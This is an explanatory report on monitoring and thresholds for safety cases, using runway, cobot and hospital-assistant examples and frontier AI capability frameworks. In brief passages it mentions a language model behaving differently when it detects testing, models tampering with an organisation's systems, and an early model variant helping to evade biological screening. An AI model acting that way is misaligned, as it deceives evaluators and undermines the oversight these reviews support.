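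Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, also derive indicators from defeaters, with a system that helps cars through construction zones as their example. The author of a safety case can also leave a claim open on purpose. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* puts placeholders in the diagram for claims that can be settled only with data from operation, and links each placeholder to the monitor that will provide the data.

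A trigger does little good if nobody has to respond to it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends stating, for each monitored condition, what response is required, by when, and which person or body is responsible for resolving it. The deadline matters because a correct alarm can still come too late for anyone to intervene safely.

### Rules that change the argument

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed linking monitors directly to changes in the safety case. In its lifecycle of four activities, the owner identifies where the safety case is uncertain, monitors data relevant to those uncertainties, analyses the data to update confidence in the claims, and responds by changing the system or the argument.

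The links take the form of rules, each pairing a condition on the data with an action on the safety case. Software can carry out some actions, and others become tasks for an engineer. The pump's maker might write two such rules:

- If the supplier's version number differs from the one in the safety case, mark every test of the old model as out of date.
- If the assistant recommends a dose more often than the limit allows, ask a clinician to review the filter within a day.

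Software can safely apply the version rule because the rule only withdraws support from claims. A rule that restored support automatically would be riskier, since a mistake in it could leave a false claim looking sound.

The 2015 paper was a proposal with an aviation example, and tools have since put parts of it into practice. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* (Cârlan, 2023) describes a commercial product that draws data from databases and issue trackers, keeps evaluating the indicators, and updates the status of the claims. The NASA researchers' tool, AdvoCATE, can colour claims green, orange or red. Denney and colleagues give two possible rules for when a claim turns red. Under the strict rule, it turns red as soon as one of its supporting claims does, while under the permissive rule it doesn't turn red as long as any supporting claim is green. The permissive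 rule makes sense where the supporting claims are alternatives, such as two separate tests of the same property. It would be dangerous for the pump's hazard claims, because protection against infection doesn't make up for a wrong dose.

### An aircraft that taxis itself

A breached indicator shows which part of the argument may have failed, but not how much the risk has risen. Denney and Pai (2024) set out to measure this increase in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller keeps it near the centreline. The risk is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

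The engineers draw the risk as a bow tie, a diagram that runs from causes on the left, through a hazard in the middle, to harm on the right, with barriers in between. The hazard here is the aircraft straying too far from the centreline. Its causes include a controller fault and dirt or weather obscuring the centreline markings. One barrier before the hazard disengages the neural network when its guidance goes wrong, and emergency braking is a barrier after the hazard. Each cause has a probability, and each barrier has an "integrity", the probability that it works when needed. The engineers use these probabilities to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the runway.

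#### Deriving the indicators

The indicators come from the same diagram. If the approved limit is one runway departure per million taxi operations, the top-level indicator counts departures over a million operations. The engineers divide the overall limit into targets for the causes and barriers, and turn each target into an indicator. These lower-level indicators produce data much sooner, because markings disappear and barriers fail far more often than aircraft leave runways.

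The worked example covers taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility and without crosswind. The barrier that disengages the neural network failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated integrity is 75%. To be conservative, Denney and Pai set the target one standard deviation higher, at about 83%. Their indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.

Ten operations are too few for this limit to be informative. A barrier that still worked exactly 75% of the time would have a 47% chance of failing at least three times in ten operations, so it would breach the indicator about half the time even if nothing had changed.

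#### Revising the risk

Now suppose the operator lets the neural network stay engaged for longer before the barrier cuts in, so that aircraft leave the runway faster. Over the next 10 operations, the barrier fails to meet the original requirement 4 times. Denney and Pai insist on keeping the original definition of failure, because otherwise the operator could relax that definition along with the barrier, and the record would show no change.

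They combine the new results with the tests by Bayesian updating, which here amounts to adding up the successes and dividing by the total number of trials:

updated integrity = (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) ≈ 0.71

They also raise the estimated frequency of obscured markings, from 5% to 6.7%. Putting both figures back into the bow tie raises the probability of leaving the runway from about 16 to 24 per million operations. (The limit of one per million served only to show how to write an indicator. In the worked example, Denney and Pai assume that the higher baseline has been approved.) They call the new probability divided by the approved one the risk ratio:

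risk ratio = 23.86 ÷ 16.00 ≈ 1.49

The risk stays in the same broad category, so a reviewer who looked only at categories would see no change. Next, the operator lets aircraft stray further from the centreline before emergency braking starts. This raises the probability of a runway departure to about 240 per million operations, which is fifteen times the baseline and above the approved limit. Yet an operator who only counted runway departures would have a 79% chance of seeing none in the next 1,000 operations.

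Operators loosen one precaution after another, each time for a sensible reason, and the lack of accidents makes their decisions seem right. Denney and Pai call this "practical drift". Plotting the risk ratio over time could reveal the drift before an accident happens.

The example also contains an inconsistency. To update the barrier's integrity, Denney and Pai count the six operations without a failure as successes, which implies that the aircraft needed the barrier all ten times. To update the frequency of obscured markings, they count only four occurrences, which implies that it needed the barrier four times. If it needed the barrier four times, the barrier failed every time, and the risk along this path rises by a factor of about 1.8. If it needed the barrier all ten times, the factor is about 2.2. Mixing the two counts gives about 1.5. The numbers are illustrative, but a real owner would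 have to record every occasion on which a barrier is needed, as well as every failure, to avoid this inconsistency.

In Denney and colleagues' earlier scheme, if the risk has risen but remains below the approved limit, the owner either strengthens the weak barriers or accepts the increase. If the risk exceeds the limit, the owner stops operating the system and reassesses the design. Acting on a single estimate would be rash with so little data. Denney and Pai's prototype uses only average values in the calculation, and they plan to add the uncertainty around those averages.

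#### Consistency

Indicators can stop matching the argument. An engineer might delete a claim but leave its indicator running, or add a claim containing a number that nobody measures. Denney and Pai call the argument and indicators "consistent" if they match in both directions, and they define this with two operations. Extraction takes an argument and returns the indicators that belong to it. Embedding takes a set of indicators and returns a bare argument built around them, which follows the bow tie from harm back to causes.

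- Extracting the indicators from the full argument and embedding them again must give a bare argument that the full one contains. The full argument may include more reasoning.
- Embedding the indicators and extracting them again must return exactly the same indicators.

The first condition requires every indicator to have a reason in the argument, and the second requires every measurable part of the argument to have an indicator. In the taxiing case, a claim about emergency braking without any count of braking failures would violate the second condition.

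Consistency in this sense doesn't show that the thresholds are sensible or that the list of causes is complete. The definition also doesn't yet cover changes to the bow tie itself, such as replacing one barrier with another.

### How quickly should confidence fall?

Bayesian updating gives old and new observations equal weight, so a long test record can outweigh new evidence of a problem. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* to lower confidence immediately after a breach and restore it slowly. They tested it in a driving simulator on a neural network that detects traffic cones.

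In tests before the simulation, the network had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7%. If ten frames in a row then went badly, counting each as one more missed cone would only lower the figure to 95.3%.

Herd and colleagues split the assessment of each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* good observations and *s* bad ones, they are:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

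uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

A window of ten good frames gives a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Merging such windows into the claim slowly reduces its uncertainty. When a window contains breaches, an extra step moves part of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from that window. In the simulation, the network missed several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly.

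This makes a good alarm, but the resulting number is no longer the probability of any particular event, and its size depends on how severe a penalty the designers chose. The threshold also matters a great deal, because a frame counts as bad only if the network misses at least half of the cones within range. A network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never breach this indicator, and each window would add to the belief that it performs well.

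The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, but nobody has a list of true positions for the objects on a real road. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, it has no record of the miss unless another sensor detects the pedestrian or a person notices. The indicator for missed pedestrians therefore needs a second source of information.

### Robots that work beside people

Collaborative robots, or cobots, share a workspace with people without a fence between them. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) study cobots because dynamic safety cases still had few practical applications. They use cobot safety standards to shape the safety case and look for indicators that the owner can derive from the case and measure while the robot works. The techniques differ by safety feature: force limits, speed limits, and hand-guiding, where a worker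 moves the arm directly. They also propose a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real robot, to cover situations that the robot rarely meets.

*Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) measures the distance between the robot and parts of the worker's body, the robot's speed, and the direction the worker's head is facing. Formulas convert these measurements into hazard indicators. Head direction is an imperfect proxy for attention, since a worker can face the robot without paying attention to it.

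The robot can slow down whenever a hazard score of this kind is high, which protects the worker at that moment. The owner can also count how often the score is high and compare the count with what the safety case assumed. If the safety case assumes that workers seldom reach past a moving arm, but they are recorded doing it forty times a shift, the assumption is false even if the robot slowed down every time.

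### How many uses does it take?

Suppose the pump's maker claims that the assistant recommends a dose in at most 1 of 10,000 conversations. After *n* conversations without a failure, how confident can the maker be? If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence:

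upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean conversations. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000.

This assumes that the maker would notice every failure and that the failure rate stays the same. When the supplier replaces the model, the count starts again, unless the maker can argue that the old record still applies. An assistant with 500 conversations a day needs two months to reach 30,000, so it would never reach that number if the count restarted with a new model every month.

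Detecting that a system has become worse is even harder. Suppose the true failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations, and the maker checks the count after every 10,000. The table shows how often different alarms would go off if failures are independent.

| Conversations | Alarm goes off at | False alarm, rate still 1 in 10,000 | Correct alarm, rate now 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
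| 10,000 | 2 or more failures | 26% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 4 or more failures | 1.9% | 14% |
| 10 windows of 10,000 | 4 or more in any window | 17% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 16 or more failures | 4.9% | 84% |

Denney and colleagues' scheme revises the estimate whenever the count exceeds the expected number, which is one in this case, so an alarm that followed this rule would sound at two failures. In about a quarter of all windows, it would send engineers looking for a problem that doesn't exist. Raising the alarm level to four nearly eliminates false alarms in any one window, but it misses the doubling six times out of seven. Even at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm over 52 windows, one for each week of the year, is 63%. Engineers who have chased several false alarms may start to dismiss the alarm by reflex, like the train drivers with their buzzer.

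The last two rows of the table use the same 100,000 conversations. Counting them together gives fewer false alarms and more correct ones than checking ten separate windows, because the count in each window restarts from zero. But the maker may have to wait for most of the 100,000 conversations before getting an alarm. One compromise is to keep a running total and also check each week for a sudden jump. The two checks can lead to different responses. Two failures in a week might justify reading the transcripts, while sixteen in 100,000 conversations might justify restricting the assistant.

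Small changes take far more data to detect. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's trigger is a 10% rise in missed pedestrians. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an operator would need to monitor the fleet for a period in which it would normally have about 640 misses. A large fleet could collect that much data if misses by a single detector are common, but collisions would be too rare.

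Operating conditions also vary. *CUBICS* (2026) criticises runtime monitors for usually reporting only whether a limit was broken, without a probability of failure, and for ignoring uncertainty about the conditions at the time. In the taxiing example, someone has to decide which operations took place at dusk in poor visibility before they can be counted. If the pump assistant fails mostly at night, its performance will appear to decline in a month with more night-time conversations, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

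### What indicators miss

Many harms go unreported. If patients report one in ten of the conversations in which the assistant recommends a dose, a true rate of 10 in 10,000 looks like 1 in 10,000, and the indicator stays within its limit. The count can also rise just because more people report, for instance after a news story. The maker can avoid both problems by having clinicians grade a random sample of conversations. By the 3/n rule, though, 3,000 graded conversations without a failure only support a limit of 1 in 1,000. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000, which would be expensive to grade.

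Other harms take years to appear. High blood sugar damages the eyes and kidneys slowly, so if a model's advice keeps it slightly too high, the damage may appear long after the maker has replaced that model. A leading indicator, such as patients' average glucose level, provides earlier evidence. Its usefulness depends on how well it predicts the later harm, so UL 4600 recommends checking predictions against outcomes. A new system may not have any outcomes to check against yet.

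Operating data accumulates too slowly to confirm limits on rare catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues' limit for an event that kills at least 1,000 people was one in ten million per year, and confirming it by the 3/n rule would take 30 million years of operation. Engineers can instead measure each barrier's failure rate separately, as in the taxiing example. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 times, independently, both fail together once in a million times, and about 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support that figure. But if something disables both at once in 1 of 10,000 cases, they fail together about a hundred times as often, and testing one barrier at a time would probably never reveal this.

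Behaviour can also change between testing and use. Denney and Pai's update adds test results to operating results, which assumes that the tests represent real operations. But patients may phrase their questions differently from the people who wrote the test, and a language model may respond differently when it detects that it is being tested. In either case, a large set of good test results would hide a poor record in use, so the maker should examine the operating data separately before combining them with other data. The operating data may also mislead if the maker collects them only on wards where staff know about the monitoring and correct the assistant's mistakes.

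Monitors also fail, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts among the causes. A dashboard that has stopped receiving data can look the same as one for a system with no failures, unless someone also monitors whether data are arriving.

Ratiu and colleagues suggest "meta-indicators", which check the indicators themselves. One looks for losses that occurred without any earlier breach lower down in the safety case. If a dose that the assistant recommended harms a patient, and neither the test results nor the filter's record had shown a problem beforehand, the maker has to find out what it should have been measuring. This only works for losses the maker learns about, so it would miss harm that patients never report.

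## Why does one system need several safety thresholds, and how are they combined?

A single failure limit for the whole insulin pump would be either too loose for dosing or needlessly expensive to meet for the display, so engineers usually give each function its own limit. The best-known scheme comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems first published in 1998.

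### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 covers functions that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, such as shutting a valve when a tank is about to overflow. Engineers assess the hazard, work out how reliable the function must be, and express the result as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The standard has one scale for functions needed at most once a year and another for functions needed more often or continuously.

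| SIL | Used at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Used more often or continuously: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

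Suppose the ordinary level control on a chemical tank fails once in ten years, and the plant's owner can tolerate one overflow in 50,000 years. The emergency valve may then fail in at most 1 of 5,000 emergencies:

(1 ÷ 50,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 1 ÷ 5,000

This puts the valve in SIL 3.

The scheme fits learned systems badly. Relays wear out at random, so engineers can count failures across thousands of them and predict how often similar relays will fail. A programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 applies its target rates only to random hardware faults, as Adler and Klaes point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). For software, the integrity level determines which development and testing methods engineers should use, but the standard attaches no failure rate to those methods.

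Many of the methods make little sense for a neural network. At high integrity levels, for example, engineers may have to run tests that exercise every decision in the code. A neural network's behaviour depends on its numerical weights, and most of its code runs on every input, so a few tests could cover the code but reveal almost nothing about what the network will do.

Adler and Klaes doubt that a standards committee could solve the problem by writing new tables of methods for machine learning, because the new methods should be as effective at each level as the old ones, and the standards contain no measure of how effective the old ones are. They also note that a SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, whereas models for common classification tasks got between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 inputs wrong, even after developers had taken many of the usual precautions. Newer models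 make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but showing that one meets such a strict limit still takes a long failure-free record.

A system can also be unsafe while working as specified. Adler and Klaes describe mobile robots that steer around obstacles in an open work yard. If the engineers never thought of cyclists, a robot can hit one and still have a failure rate of zero when measured against its specification.

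Adler and Klaes therefore recommend arguing for each system why the chosen measures are sufficient. The owner can still set a separate limit for each function, but has to justify the limit and the evidence for it in the safety case, because no table specifies either.

### Limits on risk, capability and computing power

Using integrity levels also requires engineers to list a system's functions. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI model, so developers and regulators set thresholds on other quantities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three of these quantities.

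| Threshold on | Example | Ease of measurement | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (likelihood and severity of harm) | In US aviation, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours | Very hard for AI | Basis for setting capability thresholds |
| Capability | The model can attack well-protected computer systems without human help | Moderate, through tests | Main trigger for extra safeguards |
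| Computing power used in training | Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a systemic risk | Easy, even early in development | First filter for closer scrutiny |

Computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Of the three, computing power is the easiest to measure but the weakest guide to harm. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but not what the model will be able to do. Tests can show what the model can do, but the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

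Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then work out how a capability could lead to harm, and look for the level of capability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards.

An invented example shows how much the capability threshold depends on the assumptions. Suppose a regulator will accept at most an extra 1 in 1,000 chance per year that criminals shut down a city's power grid. Analysts believe that five groups try each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The model may then add at most 2 in 10,000 to each group's chance, so the threshold is the point at which the model triples a group's chance of success. If there are actually fifty groups, the model may add only 0.2 in 10,000 to each group's chance, and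 the threshold falls to a 20% increase. Nobody knows the number of groups well enough to say which threshold is right.

### Should frontier AI have risk thresholds?

Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds mainly because they concern the harm itself. A company that relies on a stand-in for harm may restrict a harmless capability or miss a dangerous one. Risk thresholds can also use the same unit in every domain. Capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may unintentionally correspond to very different numbers of expected deaths, leading a company to spend too much on one danger and too little on the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could avoid this imbalance by estimating the risks without setting a limit.

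But a risk threshold obliges the company to act on its risk estimates. Setting the threshold in advance also gives the company less room to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. And a threshold leaves the choice of safety measures open, which is useful because today's best measures may soon be obsolete.

However, the risks of AI are extremely hard to estimate. AI has so many uses, many of them both beneficial and dangerous, that any list of the ways it could cause harm is likely to be incomplete. A fixed limit on risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Whoever sets the limit must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

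Companies have an incentive to produce low risk estimates, which weakens the argument that a fixed limit restrains them. A company that can't raise the limit can still lower its risk estimate by assuming there are five hostile groups instead of fifty. Publishing the assumptions would help, because outsiders can dispute the number of groups more easily than a verdict of "acceptable". Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until the estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

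Some published estimates are words rather than numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", as SC Media reported in *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Without a number for each rating, a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

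### Stricter limits for worse harms

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators that limit deaths usually set several pairs of likelihood and severity rather than one figure for expected harm. For example, under one method in IEC 61508, an event that causes major injuries can be tolerable at up to 1 in 10,000 per year, one that kills a single person at up to 1 in 100,000, and one that kills several people at up to 1 in 1 million. In each case, the owner may accept the risk only if reducing it further would cost more than the improvement is worth.

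Some of this strictness follows from treating every death equally, which makes the permitted probability fall in proportion to the number of deaths. The dispute is about whether it should fall faster than that. If a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death is just acceptable, a rule that divides the permitted probability by the square of the number of deaths would allow an event that kills 1,000 people only once in 10 billion years.

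Several arguments favour making the limit for large accidents even stricter. One event that kills a thousand people in the same town may destroy hospitals, families and emergency services that could cope with a thousand separate fatal accidents, so the indirect harm can grow faster than the number of deaths. Operators learn from small accidents and make them less frequent, but they may have no chance to apply the lessons of a large enough catastrophe. Estimates for rare events are also less reliable, and a stricter limit leaves room for error.

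The main objection is that such a rule can lead to more deaths. Suppose a company can afford only one of two precautions. One would prevent a disaster that has a 1% chance of killing 100 people (one expected death), and the other would prevent small accidents that kill two people on average. Squaring the number of deaths favours preventing the disaster, even though the other precaution saves twice as many lives on average. A practical objection is that stricter limits are harder to confirm with operating data.

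The case for going further is therefore strongest for harms that people could not recover from. It is much weaker for an accident that kills ten people instead of one, where the indirect harm may be roughly proportional to the number of deaths.

### One model at several levels

AI developers mostly set capability thresholds, with separate ones for each domain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. At Critical, the safeguards must also be sufficient during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

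The three domains with thresholds are cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to advance AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's decisions for the two GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* gives the levels of three earlier models, Sol, Terra and Luna.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
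|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

A single overall level would hide these differences. Only the cybersecurity level changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was the first model at Critical. Under its definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

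In biology, GPT-6.2 Astra showed no comparable jump. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment, describes mixed changes since earlier models. Its most important finding was that an early variant of the model, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, and every variant with the full safeguards had refused throughout. A threshold on capability alone would have missed this, because the model's refusal rate had changed more than its capability in biology.

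The same level can trigger different requirements in different domains. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, for public release, safeguards against misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, adds that only cybersecurity ratings trigger safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. "High" is therefore not a common unit of risk, so levels should not be averaged across domains.

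Some dangers have no threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "research categories", including nuclear and radiological dangers and long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI was still developing tests. A model could become much more capable in one of these areas without crossing any threshold in the framework.

Other developers also separate the domains. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, as current. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, describes revised thresholds for automating AI research and, separately, for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), assesses cybersecurity separately from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

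A model can also cross a capability threshold while evaluators still judge its risk to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the policy's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

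### The threshold-comparator pattern

With several thresholds in place, someone has to turn the results into a decision. Lee and colleagues offer a reusable outline for this, the threshold-comparator pattern. They designed it for cases where thresholds on harm, computing power or autonomy may be incomplete or may conflict. Its top claim is "AI system X meets defined safety thresholds T₁–Tₙ for deployment in context C." The developer supports it with three arguments:

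- The system's safety breaks down into measurable quantities, each tied to a threshold.
- A function F, which the developer declares in advance, combines the thresholds. The developer also analyses the uncertainty in the measurements and the correlations between them.
- Policy or regulation justifies the choice of thresholds and their order of priority.

The evidence includes definitions of the measurements, test data, reports on the acceptance criteria and summaries by independent reviewers.

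Lee and colleagues write the function as F(T₁–Tₙ), with only the thresholds as input. Thresholds are fixed numbers, so the function would have the same value however badly the system performed. It presumably has to take the measured results as well.

They also leave open what F should be, and examples elsewhere in their paper use different rules. In one, a document-evaluation system is acceptable because it passes all four layers: policy, testing, control and monitoring. In another, a single risk score of 0.18 is acceptable because it is below a limit of 0.25. Their pattern for comparing a system with an existing process combines three families of measurements into one index.

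Their case study of government tenders uses that comparison pattern. It defines risk along nine dimensions, including fairness, privacy and cost, but its numerical argument concerns how often two reviewers disagree. Two humans disagreed in 3.0% of cases, and a human and an AI reviewer in 2.8%. Lee and colleagues set a limit of 5% on the difference between the processes, but they compare it with 2.8%, the new process's own rate. The actual difference is −0.2 percentage points. The system passes either way, but a limit of five percentage points on the difference would let disagreement rise from 3% to 8%. The example also doesn't show how to weigh better consistency against, say, worse privacy, which is the kind of trade-off F has to resolve.

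### Three functions in one hospital

A hypothetical hospital assistant illustrates the choice of F. It drafts letters, warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously, and sets drug doses. The hospital counts a draft with a factual error, a missed interaction or a wrong dose as a failure.

| Function | Uses per month | Limit | Failures allowed per month | Observed rate | Failures per month |
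|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 90,000 | 1 in 100 | 900 | 0.5 in 100 | 450 |
| Interaction alerts | 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.5 in 1,000 | 4.5 (average) |
| Dosing | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 20 in 10,000 | 2 |
| All uses together | 100,000 | 0.91 in 100 | 909.1 | 0.46 in 100 | 456.5 |

The pooled failure rate of 0.46% is about half the pooled limit of 0.91%, yet dosing fails at twenty times its own limit. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since a dosing function that just met its limit would fail two or more times in only about one month out of 200. The dosing failures barely affect the pooled rate because dosing makes up 1% of the uses. If drafting and alerts stayed as they are, the assistant could get 45% of doses wrong before the pooled rate exceeded its limit.

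The unit of a limit also affects how strict it is. At 1,000 doses a month, a limit of one wrong dose in 10,000 allows a failure about every 7,300 hours. SIL 1, the least strict level on the hourly scale of IEC 61508, allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A limit per use also allows more patients to be harmed as use grows. If the hospital set 10,000 doses a month with the assistant, the same limit would allow one wrong dose every month instead of every ten months.

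### Three ways to combine the results

The hospital could require the assistant to pass every threshold, or it could calculate a weighted score or let some thresholds override others. The table applies each rule to the same month of data. The weighted scores count a drafting error as 1 point and a missed interaction as 10.

| Rule | Result | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every threshold | Dosing at 20 times its limit | No function above its limit | Fail |
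| Pool all uses | 0.46% | 0.91% | Pass |
| Weighted score, wrong dose = 100 points | 695 points | 1,000 points | Pass |
| Weighted score, wrong dose = 300 points | 1,095 points | 1,020 points | Fail |
| Dosing threshold overrides the rest | Dosing at 20 times its limit | Dosing not above its limit | Stop dosing, review the rest |

#### Weighted scores

Weighting failures by severity, the obvious fix for the pooled rate, makes the decision depend on the weights chosen. The assistant passes if a wrong dose counts as much as fewer than about 260 drafting errors, and fails if it counts as much as more. Few people could say why the right number is above or below 260, and a hospital that wanted to keep the assistant running could easily defend a lower one.

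Declaring F in advance, as Lee and colleagues require, stops the hospital from choosing the weights after seeing the results, but the hospital could still choose lenient weights at the start. A reviewer can test for this by working out how bad each function could get before the score failed. With 100 points for a wrong dose, there could be more than five wrong doses a month, over fifty times the dosing limit, before the score failed.

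A weighted score suits failures that do the same kind of harm to the same people, such as two types of clerical delay. Accepting more of one in exchange for less of the other can then reduce total harm, and pooling the data gives an answer sooner. The score works badly when it lets an improvement for one patient offset an injury to another. Any pooled figure can hide a high failure rate in one group of patients, which raises a separate question of fairness.

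#### Passing every threshold

Requiring the assistant to pass every threshold avoids these trades. Good letters can't compensate for wrong doses, so the hospital doesn't need to decide how many good letters would offset a wrong dose. The developers' frameworks follow similar logic across domains. GPT-6.2 Sol is below High in self-improvement, but it still needs all the safeguards that its Critical rating in cybersecurity requires.

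But this rule doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose an aircraft has a hundred failures that could each bring it down, and each just meets the US limit of one in a billion flight-hours. The chance of losing the aircraft is then about one in ten million per flight-hour. An owner who keeps adding functions therefore needs an overall limit as well as the separate ones.

The rule can also be impossible to satisfy. Doctors ignore alerts that are usually wrong, so the hospital might add a limit on false alerts. Making the assistant more sensitive reduces missed interactions but produces more false alerts. If no setting meets both limits, every setting fails, including the one that is safest for patients. The hospital then has to improve the assistant, withdraw the alerts or decide which limit matters more.

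#### Overriding thresholds

The hospital can make that last decision in advance by setting an order of priority. It could require the assistant to meet the limit on missed interactions first, then reduce false alerts as far as possible within that limit. It could also apply the dosing limit to the dosing function alone, so that two wrong doses in a month would stop dosing, but doctors could keep using the assistant for letters while engineers investigated.

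Leaving the other functions on is safe only if they don't share the fault. Suppose the assistant got the doses wrong because it misread patients' weights. The letters might be unaffected, but any alert that depends on a patient's weight would be suspect. The correlation analysis in Lee and colleagues' pattern should reveal such links, and engineers can find many of them earlier by listing which functions use the same data and model.

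Setting priorities is risky because an owner may neglect whatever ranks low. Hundreds of bad letters can also hurt patients, for instance if a letter omits an allergy. A sensible rule for the hospital would combine the approaches. It would set separate limits on wrong doses and missed interactions, and nothing could offset a breach of either limit. It would also use a weighted score for minor errors and an overall limit on serious harm. Any error that could injure someone, including one in a letter, would count as serious.

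### Proving that every threshold holds

Measured rates can differ from true ones by chance, so the hospital also needs enough confidence that all the claims are true at once. Barrett and colleagues treated the seven components in their calculation as independent. Without that assumption, 95% confidence in each of ten claims guarantees only 50% confidence in all ten, because the 5% chances of being wrong add up if no two claims are ever wrong together. To guarantee 95% confidence in all ten, the owner could require 99.5% confidence in each.

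Higher confidence requires more data. By the 3/n rule, supporting the dosing limit at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 doses without a failure, or 30 months at 1,000 doses a month. If the hospital wanted 95% confidence in all three functions together and divided the permitted 5% of doubt equally among them, the dosing limit would need about 41 months of doses without a failure.

It is better to divide the allowed doubt unequally. Drafting and alerts produce so much data that, within about half a year, the hospital could show that each meets its limit with only 0.1% doubt. That leaves 4.8% for dosing and brings the wait back to roughly 30 months.

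Even 30 months is probably too long. The assistant currently makes about two dosing errors a month, so counting can't begin until engineers fix the function, and replacing the underlying model could restart the count.

Adding a barrier would shorten the wait. Suppose a pharmacist checks every dose, and the hospital applies its limit of 1 in 10,000 to wrong doses that reach a patient. Six months at the current rate would produce 12 errors in 6,000 doses, which puts the assistant's true error rate below about 3.2 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The pharmacist could then miss up to 3 in 100 of the errors:

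0.0032 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0001

To support that figure, the hospital could plant about 100 wrong doses among the real ones, with a second person ready to intercept them. If the pharmacist caught them all, the two results together would guarantee 90% confidence, and more data on either would raise it.

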